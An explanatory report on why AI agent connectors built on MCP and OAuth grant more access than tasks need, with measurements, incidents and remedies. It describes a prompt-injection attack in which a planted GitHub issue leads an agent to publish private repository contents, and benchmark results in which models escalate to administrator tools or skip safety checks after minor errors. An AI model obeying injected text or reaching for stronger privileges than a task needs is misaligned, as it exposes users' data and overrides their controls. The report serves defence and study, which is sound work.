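# Why AI agent connectors grant more access than tasks need: vendor incentives, precedents and remedies

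## What does an AI agent receive when a user connects an app?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps. Each tool performs one operation, such as reading an email or deleting a file. The agent runs inside a host, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which is the application where the user types requests and approves actions. To let an agent work in an outside service such as a mailbox or a calendar, the user adds a connector, a package of tools for one service (some hosts call it an app or a plugin). The company or developer that builds the connector is its vendor. Users can find connectors in the host's directory, a reviewed list similar to an app store.

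Connectors are built on two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how a host discovers and calls the tools on a connector's server. OAuth, which long predates AI agents, lets a user authorise one application to act on an account at another without sharing a password. The application instead gets a token, a credential it presents with every request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail".

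GitHub is a site where programmers keep and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files. People report bugs and ask for features by opening issues, and they propose changes to the code through pull requests, which a maintainer can then merge. If a user asks an agent to summarise the open issues of one repository, the agent needs only one read operation on one object, to fetch those issues. The model can then write the summary by itself.

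### From the click to the first tool call

In ChatGPT, the user opens Settings, then Apps, clicks Connect and goes through an authentication and permissions flow, according to OpenAI's *Apps* (2025). In Claude, according to Anthropic, the user picks a connector from the directory, reviews its description, clicks Connect and follows the prompts. In both products, connectors that run on a remote server and use OAuth go through much the same exchange.

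The host first sends the connector's server a request with no token. The server refuses it with HTTP status 401, which means a credential is missing or invalid. The refusal leads the host to the authorization server, which signs the user in and issues tokens. In the refusal, a well-built connector also lists the scopes that the request needs, and the host should then ask for those. If the refusal lists none, the host requests every scope on the server's published list, under the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol. That list is meant to include only the scopes that basic use requires, but the vendor writes it.

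The user's browser now opens at the authorization server. The user signs in and sees a consent screen, which on GitHub displays the scopes that the application requests. After the user approves, the host receives a one-time code and exchanges it for the token, which it then attaches to every request. Connectors that run on the user's machine skip most of these steps. They read a credential from the machine's settings, often a personal access token that the user has generated on the service's website.

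The host next sends `tools/list`, and the server returns an entry for each tool with its name, description and inputs. An entry may also carry annotations, the vendor's own labels, which can mark a tool as read-only. The host then merges the lists from all connected servers into a single registry for the model, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*. Until July 2026, a host had to open a session with an `initialize` message before requesting the list. GitHub (2026) announced the end of both sessions and the `initialize` message when it adopted the new version of the protocol, and each request now stands alone.

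The user's request plays no part until this point. The model reads it along with the tool descriptions, then produces a structured call to `list_issues` with the repository's owner, its name and a filter for open issues. Without the filter, GitHub returns closed issues too. The host checks its approval settings and may show the user a card to accept or decline. It then sends a `tools/call` request with the token attached. The server checks the token, fetches the issues and returns their text, which the model reads with its other input before it writes the summary. The Model Context Protocol's tools specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which one to call and when. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

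The user consented before stating any task, so the consent screen and the tool list would have looked the same if the user had wanted the agent to rewrite half the code.

### Four places where access can be narrow or broad

The token's scopes and the user's own rights together limit what an agent can access. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, a scope never gives an application more access than the user already has, so the same connector can reach more for an administrator than for an intern. Within those limits, access depends on how finely the service divides its permissions. For `list_issues`, GitHub's connector requires the `repo` scope, which also covers writing to code.

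A scope describes a kind of action but usually doesn't limit which objects the action may touch. For example, "read mail" does not specify a folder. When users can choose the objects, they often do so in the service rather than in the host. OpenAI's *Connecting GitHub to ChatGPT* sends organisation owners to GitHub's own settings to change which repositories the app can reach. Whether users have this choice can depend on how the host is registered with the service, which they never see. A host can register with GitHub as an "OAuth app", which uses scopes, or as a "GitHub App", which uses finer permissions and can be limited to selected repositories. GitHub recommends that developers consider a GitHub App, though its MCP server works with both.

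The tools shown to the model are another separate matter. GitHub's server sorts its tools into groups and switches on five by default: context, repositories, issues, pull requests and users. Those five groups contain 41 tools, according to the documentation for version 1.4.0 of the server (GitHub, 2026). A user can limit the list to chosen groups or single tools, or start the server in a read-only mode that removes every tool that writes. When GitHub (2025) introduced selection by single tool on its hosted server, it explained that a user who needed one tool for reading files and one for reading pull requests would otherwise load 27 tools.

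Last, the host decides when to ask the user for approval. ChatGPT's settings range from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions", though OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* notes that not every account or app offers all four. In Claude, owners of team and enterprise plans can set an action or a whole category of actions to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". But Hartherz warns in *Claude*, a how-to note for developers, that "Needs approval" amounts to permission when Claude runs in Auto Mode.

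A change in one of these places does not necessarily change the others. Hiding a tool, for example, does not reduce the access its token grants. GitHub's connector leaves `actions_run_trigger`, which starts automated workflows such as building and releasing software, out of its default groups. But the tool requires the same `repo` scope as `list_issues`, so a token with the scope for listing issues already has the scope for starting workflows. A configuration change can restore the tool without the user consenting to anything new. A thief who copies the token can bypass the tool list. An agent might be able to do the same if the token is in a file on the user's machine and the agent can run commands there, since it could read the file and call GitHub directly. Changing approval settings does not alter the token either. OpenAI tells users that changing an app permission does not revoke access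 already granted at the provider, and that they must disconnect the account to do that.

Counting an agent's tools can overstate what it is able to do as well as understate it. According to GitHub (2026), its server checks the scopes of a "classic" personal access token and hides the tools that the token cannot use. With OAuth, the server requests further scopes when an operation needs them (step-up authorization). With a "fine-grained" token, which a user can limit to chosen repositories and permissions, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API refuses whatever the token does not cover. An agent can therefore have a long tool list and a very narrow token.

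### Least privilege and excess access

The standard for judging this access is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if a privilege is misused. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely.

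Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, access should start from nothing and grow by explicit permission. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that when a system grants access by permission, a mistake tends to lock out somebody who should have got in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a system that works by exclusion lets somebody in, and nobody may notice. A connector that switches on five groups of tools and leaves the user to block the unwanted ones works by exclusion.

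Least privilege gives a way to define the excess. Treat access as a set of pairs, each made of an operation and an object: (list issues, repository X) is one pair, (delete a file, repository X) another. Let *A* be the set of pairs that the agent is able to carry out under its grant, and let *R* be the set that its task requires. Excess access is the difference between them:

*E* = *A* \ *R*

that is, every pair in *A* that is not in *R*. Through the connector, a pair belongs to *A* only if the token's scopes permit the operation, the token reaches the object, a visible tool can perform the operation, and the host lets the call through. Narrowing any one of the four shrinks *A*. Approval settings blur its edge, since an action that waits for a click is available only as often as the user clicks.

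For the summary, *R* has one member. The table compares *R* with a default connection to GitHub's server that uses either an ordinary OAuth app or a classic token with the scopes GitHub suggests.

| Where access is set | What the summary needs | What the connection gives |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes on the token | Reading issues | `repo`, which covers reading and writing |
| Objects reached | One repository | The user's repositories, public and private |
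| Tools shown | `list_issues` | 41 tools, of which 16 can change something |
| Approval settings | No writing at all | Anything from a prompt for every action to none, depending on the host |

The 16 include tools that merge a pull request, delete a file, push a batch of files, create a repository and edit an issue. For a user with write access to 20 repositories, `merge_pull_request` alone adds 20 pairs to *A* and none to *R*. Even `list_issues`, the one tool the task needs, adds 19 surplus pairs. The count of 41 tools understates the number of operations, because some tools bundle several. For example, the tool for pull request reviews can create, submit or delete them.

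The definition is imperfect because it gives every pair the same weight, so reading the name of a public release counts as much as deleting a file. *R* also depends on how one interprets the task. A good summary might draw on the comments under each issue, which would require a second read tool, `issue_read`. Even then, the task would not need the other 39 tools.

### Why unused permissions matter more when software chooses its actions

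A conventional program that compiles a weekly list of issues contains code for fetching issues. If its token also allows it to delete files, it will not delete any unless a programmer has written code to do so or an attacker has taken over the program. The extra permission is still bad practice, but it normally goes unused.

An agent chooses each action while it runs, based on the text in its context, rather than following a fixed list of calls, and it can choose any tool it has been shown. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe how this affects authorization in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A conventional application ties each permission check to an authenticated user, an object or a transaction. In an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and arguments composed by the model can all come between the user's request and the instruction the service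 receives. In their view, the useful question is now whose authority a request exercises and for what task, rather than which credential it carries.

Some of the text an agent reads may come from an attacker. Prompt injection is text in that content that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. In a public repository, for example, a stranger can file what looks like a bug report and include a line telling AI assistants to do something else. An agent asked to summarise the issue has to read that line. Surapani and colleagues class this as a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. They give the email inbox as another case, since the user wants the agent to read it and attackers can send instructions to it. GitHub's server has an optional lockdown mode to address this, in which several of its reading tools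 withhold text written in public repositories by users who cannot push code.

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on *A*. If the agent holds only `list_issues` on one public repository, the worst the instruction can do through the connector is spoil the summary. The default connection includes both `get_file_contents` and `add_issue_comment`, so the instruction could have the agent read a file in a private repository and publish it in a comment on the public one. This would work only if the model followed the instruction and the host allowed the comment.

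Excess access can also cause harm without an attacker. A user who types "wrap up the open issues for me" may want a summary, but an agent that also has `issue_write` may close them all. With only `list_issues`, the same misunderstanding would have produced an odd reply and left the repository unchanged.

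## How much more access do connectors grant than tasks need?

No published study has compared the capabilities of real connectors with what real users' tasks required, so *E* is still unknown for the connectors people use. Researchers have measured related quantities, such as how many tools connectors have, how many of those tools can change something, and how often a connector's permissions exceed what its own code or description calls for.

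The largest data set on connectors in ChatGPT and Claude is PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, which covers 2,517 connectors over about six weeks in May and June 2026. PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it benefits when customers worry about changes. It found that 931 connectors (37%) changed in some way. Live connectors gained 1,686 tools and requested 86 new OAuth scopes. Twenty-one connectors (under 1%) that could previously only read content gained tools that create, edit or delete it.

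The 37% figure is imprecise. PromptArmor describes the 2,517 connectors as already live, but its counts for the two directories total only 1,442 at the start and 2,468 at the end. Many of the 2,517 must have been added partway through and had less time to change, so the rate for connectors present from the start was probably higher. But the figure also counts minor changes, such as the 1,127 reworded tool descriptions, alongside new tools that delete files.

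### Growth of the two directories

| | ChatGPT, May | ChatGPT, end of June | Claude, May | Claude, end of June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 1,014 | 1,933 | 428 | 535 |
| Tools | 7,148 | 20,214 | 5,905 | 7,750 |
| Average tools per connector | 7.05 | 10.46 | 14.65 | 15.38 |
| Connectors with a write tool | 38% | 46% | 54% | 55% |
| Share of tools that write | 27.6% | 31.5% | 28.0% | 27.3% |

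These figures are PromptArmor's, and their starting dates vary. The series on write tools, for example, begins on 12 May for ChatGPT and 22 May for Claude. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) independently counted 888 apps in ChatGPT's directory on 4 May, up from 122 in December 2025, which roughly matches PromptArmor's figure. Individual connectors also differ widely from the averages. PromptArmor's separate review of Claude's directory, *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, lists five tools for Zoom and 67 for Adobe's creative software.

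Most of the growth came from new connectors. The two directories together gained about 14,900 tools, only about 11% of them through additions to existing connectors. ChatGPT's average rose mainly because its new connectors were larger, at roughly 12 tools each. That matters to someone choosing a connector today, but it does not affect a user who connected an app in April. Existing connectors gained less than one tool each on average.

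The share of tools that write rose by about four percentage points in ChatGPT's directory. It did not rise in Claude's, where connectors gained 460 write tools but read-only tools grew slightly faster. In ChatGPT, the number of actions that can delete or overwrite something tripled, from 798 to 2,415, but their share of all actions rose only from 11.2% to 11.9%. PromptArmor says these destructive actions grew faster than any other group, but by its own figures other write actions grew faster, from 1,235 to 3,990.

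### Connectors that grew after users approved them

Some connectors changed far more than the average. Dropbox went from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write rose from 3 to 10, and 4 were destructive, up from none. An agent connected to Dropbox in May to look up a document would have had three times as many Dropbox tools by the end of June for the same task.

The connector for Miro, an online whiteboard, grew from 5 tools to 31, and its write tools increased from 1 to 15. The connector for Slack, a workplace chat service, grew from 14 tools to 32, and the new ones could create channels, invite people, and edit or delete messages. The security company Zscaler added 122 tools to its Claude connector, according to the entry for 24 June. PromptArmor chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how much connectors usually grow.

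Dropbox also began adding instructions to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it acts. The number of connectors doing this started at zero, because ChatGPT had only just introduced the field for these instructions, and reached 283 by the end of June. The instructions don't change *A*, the set of things the agent is able to do, but they can change which of those things it does. Aleph's connector, for example, includes an instruction to call a feedback tool whenever another tool returns wrong or misleading results. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work, though it says most connectors use the field to help agents work with their tools.

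Other evidence on how often connectors change is mixed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with changing servers, found that vendors had modified 32.5% of servers' initial tools by the latest versions and deprecated another 22.1%. Changes appear much less common in the public MCP registry, a catalogue of servers that *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed for 89 days. According to a summary of that study in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), the descriptions of only 8.6% of 19,099 servers were ever rewritten, and the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes.

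These results can both be right because the registry describes servers, not their tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions. A vendor could therefore double its list of tools without changing anything in the registry, and a researcher could not use it to check PromptArmor's tool counts.

### Did the new tools need fresh consent?

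The 1,686 new tools and 86 new scopes work out to about 20 new tools for each new scope. Most of the new tools may have run on scopes users had already granted, without anyone asking those users again.

The ratio alone does not establish that, because one scope can cover hundreds of operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) analysed the tables in which Google and Microsoft publish what each scope permits. Google's `bigquery` scope, for its data-analysis service, authorises 286 methods across ten services. Microsoft's `Directory.ReadWrite.All` reaches 355 endpoints when an app uses it without a signed-in user. A few dozen new scopes of that size could have covered all 1,686 tools.

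The distribution of the new scopes is better evidence. Slack gained 33 of them, the finance company Brex 16 and Dropbox 8, which leaves 29 for everyone else. At most 32 connectors therefore requested a new scope, even if each of those 29 belonged to a different one. Those 32 would have had to add more than 26 tools each on average to account for most of the new tools, but Slack added only 18 and Dropbox 16. Most new tools therefore probably appeared in connectors that requested no new scope.

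It is harder to tell whether users gave fresh consent. Scope counts are an imperfect record of access. When Dropbox had eight tools, three of which could write, PromptArmor listed no scopes for it, so the tools must have had permissions that PromptArmor didn't list. Slack's jump from one scope to 34 might partly reflect the vendor splitting a broad permission into narrower ones, which would be an improvement.

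Some connectors have no OAuth scopes to widen. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the open internet. Only 30.45% used OAuth, while 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys and 40.55% had no authentication. Adding a tool to a server without OAuth cannot trigger an OAuth consent screen. However, these servers came from internet scans, not from a host's reviewed directory, where OAuth may be far more common.

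A host can also ask for the user's consent in other ways, such as showing an approval card when the agent first calls a new tool, and a directory may review updates. PromptArmor writes that changes rarely trigger a notification or a new request for consent, but it doesn't report how many prompts users saw. The evidence therefore supports the inference about scopes, with some uncertainty, but the inference about consent remains untested.

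A new tool that the task does not need adds to the connector's excess access, even if it comes with no new scope. Scopes can also outlast the tools that needed them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that vendors add permissions for new features but do not reduce them when they retire old ones. It gives this as an example of a threat and does not measure how often it happens.

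### Many tools, powerful tools and unneeded tools

The number of tools a connector has doesn't show how powerful they are or how many of them the user's task doesn't need. A connector with 40 tools that each read a different weather report would have little power, while a connector with a single tool that runs any command on the user's computer would have a lot. Whether either connector's access is excessive depends on the task, since a programmer may need to run commands.

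Most of the large MCP studies measure what connectors can do. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications for calls to sensitive functions. It found network calls in 1,438 applications, system calls such as starting another program in 1,237, and file operations in 613. It treats these calls as threats, and a compromised server could abuse them. But the scan did not compare the calls with what each application was for. A connector for an online service has to use the network, and one that edits documents has to open files.

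The server study by Zhou and colleagues instead measures whether a stranger can gain access. Most of the servers in a random sample of those without authentication were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records. That server's tools may have been exactly the ones its owner needed; the fault was the lack of authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found an even more dangerous combination across 640 internet-facing servers, where 687 tools for running system commands required no credential. These tools are powerful and unprotected, but the people who installed them may still have needed them.

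For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, an average of about nine per server. Stein used a language model to sort them into tools that read data, tools that reason and tools that act on something outside the model. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%.

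"Use" here means downloads of server packages, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. Each download counts as one use of every tool in the package, so installing a server with ten tools to use one of them counts as using all ten. The 65% mixes the tools people wanted with whatever came in the same package, and a measure of excess would need to separate the two. The data also leave out ready-made connectors that users add in Claude's app. Much of the rise came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, so it is weak evidence that connectors for mail or calendars became broader. Among published tools, regardless of downloads, 36% could act.

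### Attempts to measure what is unneeded

Identifying unneeded access requires a standard of need. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) used similar apps as the standard in a study of third-party apps for Microsoft 365. These apps are not agent connectors, but they also get their access through OAuth. Microsoft's marketplace listed 8,232 of them, but even after combining several sources, the researchers could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069.

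They sorted these apps into 24 groups by their descriptions, then ran three algorithms that look for outliers within each group. All three flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%. The outliers included the project-management app monday.com, which requested permission to change the sign-in methods of every user in an organisation, and Vacation Tracker, which manages time off and could edit everybody's calendar.

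Some of the 13% may be unusual for good reasons, so the figure does not estimate how many apps have too much access. The algorithms flagged one app for having too few permissions, and two others because they used narrow permissions that most developers ignore. The researchers inspected eight outliers by hand and concluded that six had permissions that looked excessive or hard to justify, though their descriptions clearly support that conclusion for only four. Comparing similar apps also misses any excess that a whole group shares. For example, two notification apps requested access to read Teams conversations, which a language model classified as out of line with their purpose. The algorithms did not flag them because many other notification apps requested the same access.

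An app's own description is a more direct standard for what it needs. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and compared the data each one requested with what its described features would need. They judged that 50 (81%) requested too much. The sample is small, and the comparison rests on the judgement of two authors, who labelled the apps independently and then settled their differences. The excess may not be the developers' fault, because the researchers note that Google often offers no narrower scope. An app that only needs flight confirmations, for example, must request access to the whole mailbox.

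*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of any study to measuring unneeded access in MCP connectors. It searched 10,862 MCP servers for those that work with SQL databases and obtained the code of 254. For each one, it compared the database privileges requested in the setup instructions with the operations in the code, using three levels: reading data, changing data and administering the database. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions requested a higher level than the code used. For 47 servers, the instructions requested full administrative control, though the code of 31 of those contained only commands to read data and add new rows. One server's instructions recommended an account with unrestricted privileges for reading three tables of metadata.

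Ma and colleagues do compare access with need, but they measure what the server's code needs rather than what the user's task needs. If the code can delete rows and the user only wants a total, they count no excess. They also count none if a server can read every table but uses only one, because both count as reading. Their figure is too low in these respects. It could be too high for servers that let the model write its own database commands, because commands written at run time do not appear in the code. It could also be too high where an administrator ignores the instructions and supplies an account with fewer permissions. Databases are also a special case, and the 254 servers are about 2% of those the researchers started with.

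People also hold permissions they do not use, and a connector that works through a user's account may inherit them. The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) from Oso, which sells authorization software, found that 2.4 million workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. But workers may still need permissions they did not use in that period, such as an accountant's permission to close the annual books.

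*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured excess against the task itself, almost as *E* does, but separately at each step of a job. Suppose an agent must read a file, change a setting and send a message, each of which needs its own permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two too many at every step, for a total of six. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the excess is zero, then one, then two, for a total of three. If it receives each permission only when needed and gives it up after use, the total is zero.

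The researchers applied this count to 12 workflows in storage, communication and cloud operations. An agent with full access to its area had an average surplus of 117.33, of which 91.33 came from permissions that no step required. When the agent had exactly the permissions the task needed but held them from start to finish, the surplus was 26. Even a perfectly chosen grant therefore leaves some excess if it lasts for the whole task. These figures don't show how large the gap between the two surpluses would be for real connectors, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and decided what full access included.

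Applying the method to real connectors would require a record of the tasks people give their agents, and Xu notes that no public data set contains one. He instead generated tasks from Google's and Microsoft's tables, and found that a task does not always have a single smallest grant. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of account or app, had at least two minimal grants, each permitting something the other did not, compared with 3.2% of the tasks built from Google's resources. Listing a user's Google Analytics accounts, for example, takes a single method. The smallest sufficient scopes are `analytics.readonly`, which authorises 73 methods across three services, and `analytics.edit`, which authorises 148 across two. A vendor that chose the read-only scope would still receive permission for 72 methods the task does not use.

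## Does the excess access cause harm?

Permission to call 72 unneeded methods does no damage while they go unused. It becomes harmful if an agent calls one by mistake, an attacker gains control of the access, or the model picks a powerful tool when a weaker one would be enough. The evidence on accidents and attacks comes from individual incidents. Researchers have tested how models choose tools in simulations.

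### Accidents

Business Insider and other outlets reported in October 2026 that an agent handling the personal finances of Shane Mac, a chief executive, had posted his bank balances in his company's Slack. The post also covered what he was spending his money on (Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*). Mac was using Grok Bot, which gives a user several agents that share one cloud computer and sign in to the user's apps and websites from there (SpaceXAI, 2026, *Introducing Grok Bot*). Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, traces the leak to that shared computer. Because Mac's agents used one set of connections, the finance agent could post in the company's Slack.

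Narrower permissions at the bank would not have prevented this, because an agent that reports on spending has to read balances, and a read-only connection allows that. The excess was the connection to Slack, which the finance agent didn't need. If each agent had had its own connections, this one could have reported only to Mac. Separate connections might also be easier to set up here than narrower ones, because an agent that signs in to a website as its user may have no OAuth scopes to narrow.

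The other accident happened during a routine code review. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file. Instead, it collected all the variables on the computer, from which programs often read settings and passwords, and leaked live passwords. A code review needs only the code and perhaps a few settings. If the assistant had run under an account that could not read the passwords, the missing file might have spoiled the review but would not have exposed them.

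### Stolen tokens and planted instructions

Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's chat product for websites. The companies had connected Drift to Salesforce so that it could record conversations with potential buyers. Google's Threat Intelligence Group estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations, and reported that the attackers searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the support cases that the attackers had copied from its account.

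A chat product needs to create leads and look up contacts to record sales conversations. It does not usually need years of support cases, though some customers may have used Drift for support too. If the grant had left out the cases, the attackers would not have got Cloudflare's tokens. A narrower grant would have reduced the theft but not prevented it, because the attackers would still have got the contact details that Drift needed.

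The web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a related incident in April 2026. An employee had used a work account to sign up for an AI office product made by Context.ai. According to Context.ai, the employee granted the product "Allow All" permissions in Google Workspace, which holds a company's mail and documents. Attackers who had broken into Context.ai used its access to take over the employee's Google account. From there they reached some of Vercel's internal systems and read settings that customers had not marked as sensitive.

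If the attackers had had access to only one folder of documents, they could have read it but probably could not have taken over the account. Context.ai also pointed to Vercel's configuration, which had apparently let an employee grant such broad access. A narrower grant would not have prevented the break-in at Context.ai or made the settings better protected, but it might well have kept the attackers from reaching them.

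Prompt injection lets an attacker exploit a token without stealing it. In a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The case is evidence that the attack works, not that anyone lost data to it, although *MCP-38* describes it as the work of attackers.

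Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) write in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that a token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack but would soon get in the way. The user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository.

An agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination called the "lethal trifecta", can leak data to an attacker even if each permission looks reasonable alone. Reviewing connectors one at a time can therefore miss the danger. No attacker was involved in the leak by Mac's agent, which needed only private data and a channel to the wrong people.

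### When the model picks the stronger tool

A model can use more power than it needs on an ordinary task, even with nobody interfering. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often this happens. It has 544 simulated scenarios in eight domains: business, coding, databases, education, government, healthcare, infrastructure and media. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three have higher privilege: they might act with an administrator's authority, skip a safety check, expose more data, affect more people or systems, or make a lasting change where a temporary one would do.

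The comparison is fair only if the ordinary tools are sufficient, so the researchers used two language models to check every tool and kept only those that passed both checks. Two human annotators then reviewed the scenarios and discarded unclear ones.

The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the service is briefly unavailable, but a second call succeeds. The stronger tools work the first time. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent calls a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

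In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, first called the enrolment tool that student advisers use and got a temporary error. It then called an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through, bypassing the rules. It could have retried the first tool or used either of two other ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models in the main test made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to take an administrator's authority or skip a safety check than to affect more people or systems. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, took an administrator's authority in 42.4% of the scenarios testing for that, skipped a safety check in 45.7% of those testing for that, and affected more people or systems in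 13.1% of the scenarios for that category.

Errors seem to cause much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in 5 scenarios, but it switched to a stronger tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by running the same scenarios without errors on three small models. Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked immediately and in 56.6% when there were errors. For Qwen3-30B, the rate rose from 6.1% to 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 12.9% because it almost never moved to a stronger tool after an error.

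These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because ordinary tools don't usually fail on every first call. But ToolPrivBench also doesn't count cases where an agent tries all three ordinary tools once and then turns to a stronger one, even though a retry would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues counted those cases too. Kimi K2.5's over-privileged rate was 18.0%, but it used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. Turning to a stronger tool after all three ordinary ones fail is more defensible than doing so after one error, since the agent could not know that a retry would succeed. A person in that position might also go to an administrator, but the administrator could refuse.

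ToolPrivBench measures which tools agents choose, but not whether those choices cause damage. The tools are simulated, and the stronger ones do complete the task. In a real system, skipping a check would cause harm only when the check would have caught a problem. Still, an agent can choose a stronger tool only if it has access to it, so leaving that tool out of the grant prevents the choice, whichever model the host uses. The choice can become possible again if the connector gains tools after the user approves it.

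### Training agents to use less power

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower its over-privileged rate. After this training, Ministral-8B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less harmful, yet its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because enrolling a student is not a harmful request, so the training would not teach a model to refuse it.

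Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models to prefer weaker tools, first on 1,994 worked examples and then with rewards on 1,199 separate prompts. The reward was 1 for finishing with ordinary tools alone, 0.3 for using a stronger tool only after trying every ordinary one, and −1 for using a stronger tool too early. It also included small adjustments for length and efficiency.

Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the lowest rate among the three models was 18.9%. On tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use, the models kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores. The practice prompts did not overlap with the benchmark, but in both, the ordinary tools failed once and then always worked. The models may partly have learned that a retry always works, which would help them less with real services.

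### Telling agents how powerful each tool is

Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler remedy in October 2026. They labeled each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In a scenario about changing an employee's manager, the ordinary tools had labels such as "write, cost 3/10", while a tool that wrote directly to the employee database had "administer, cost 8/10". The agent could ignore the labels.

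The researchers ran all 544 scenarios on eight models with no help, with labels, with an instruction to use the least privilege and retry at the same level first, and with both the labels and the instruction. In a control, the labels gave response times instead. The table shows three of these conditions, as percentages of scenarios. "Too early" means the agent used a stronger tool before trying every ordinary one. "Safe" means it finished the task without any stronger tool.

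| Model | Too early, no help | Too early, labels | Too early, both | Safe, no help | Safe, labels | Safe, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
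| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

Privilege labels reduced early use of stronger tools by every model except Claude, which almost never used them early to begin with. Response-time labels did not reduce it for any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege rather than the extra text.

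However, labels alone often only delayed the use of stronger tools. On Qwen3.5-397B, early use fell by 19.3 percentage points, but use after trying all three ordinary tools rose by 15.1 points. In a typical example, the model was trying to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and used a stronger one. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same stronger one. With both, it retried the first tool, which worked.

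A low safe score can have different causes. Claude often tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That leaves the task unfinished, but many users would prefer it to Claude using administrator access without being asked. Llama's score fell with labels because it often called tools that did not exist. The instruction alone raised Claude's safe score to 30.0%, more than the combination did.

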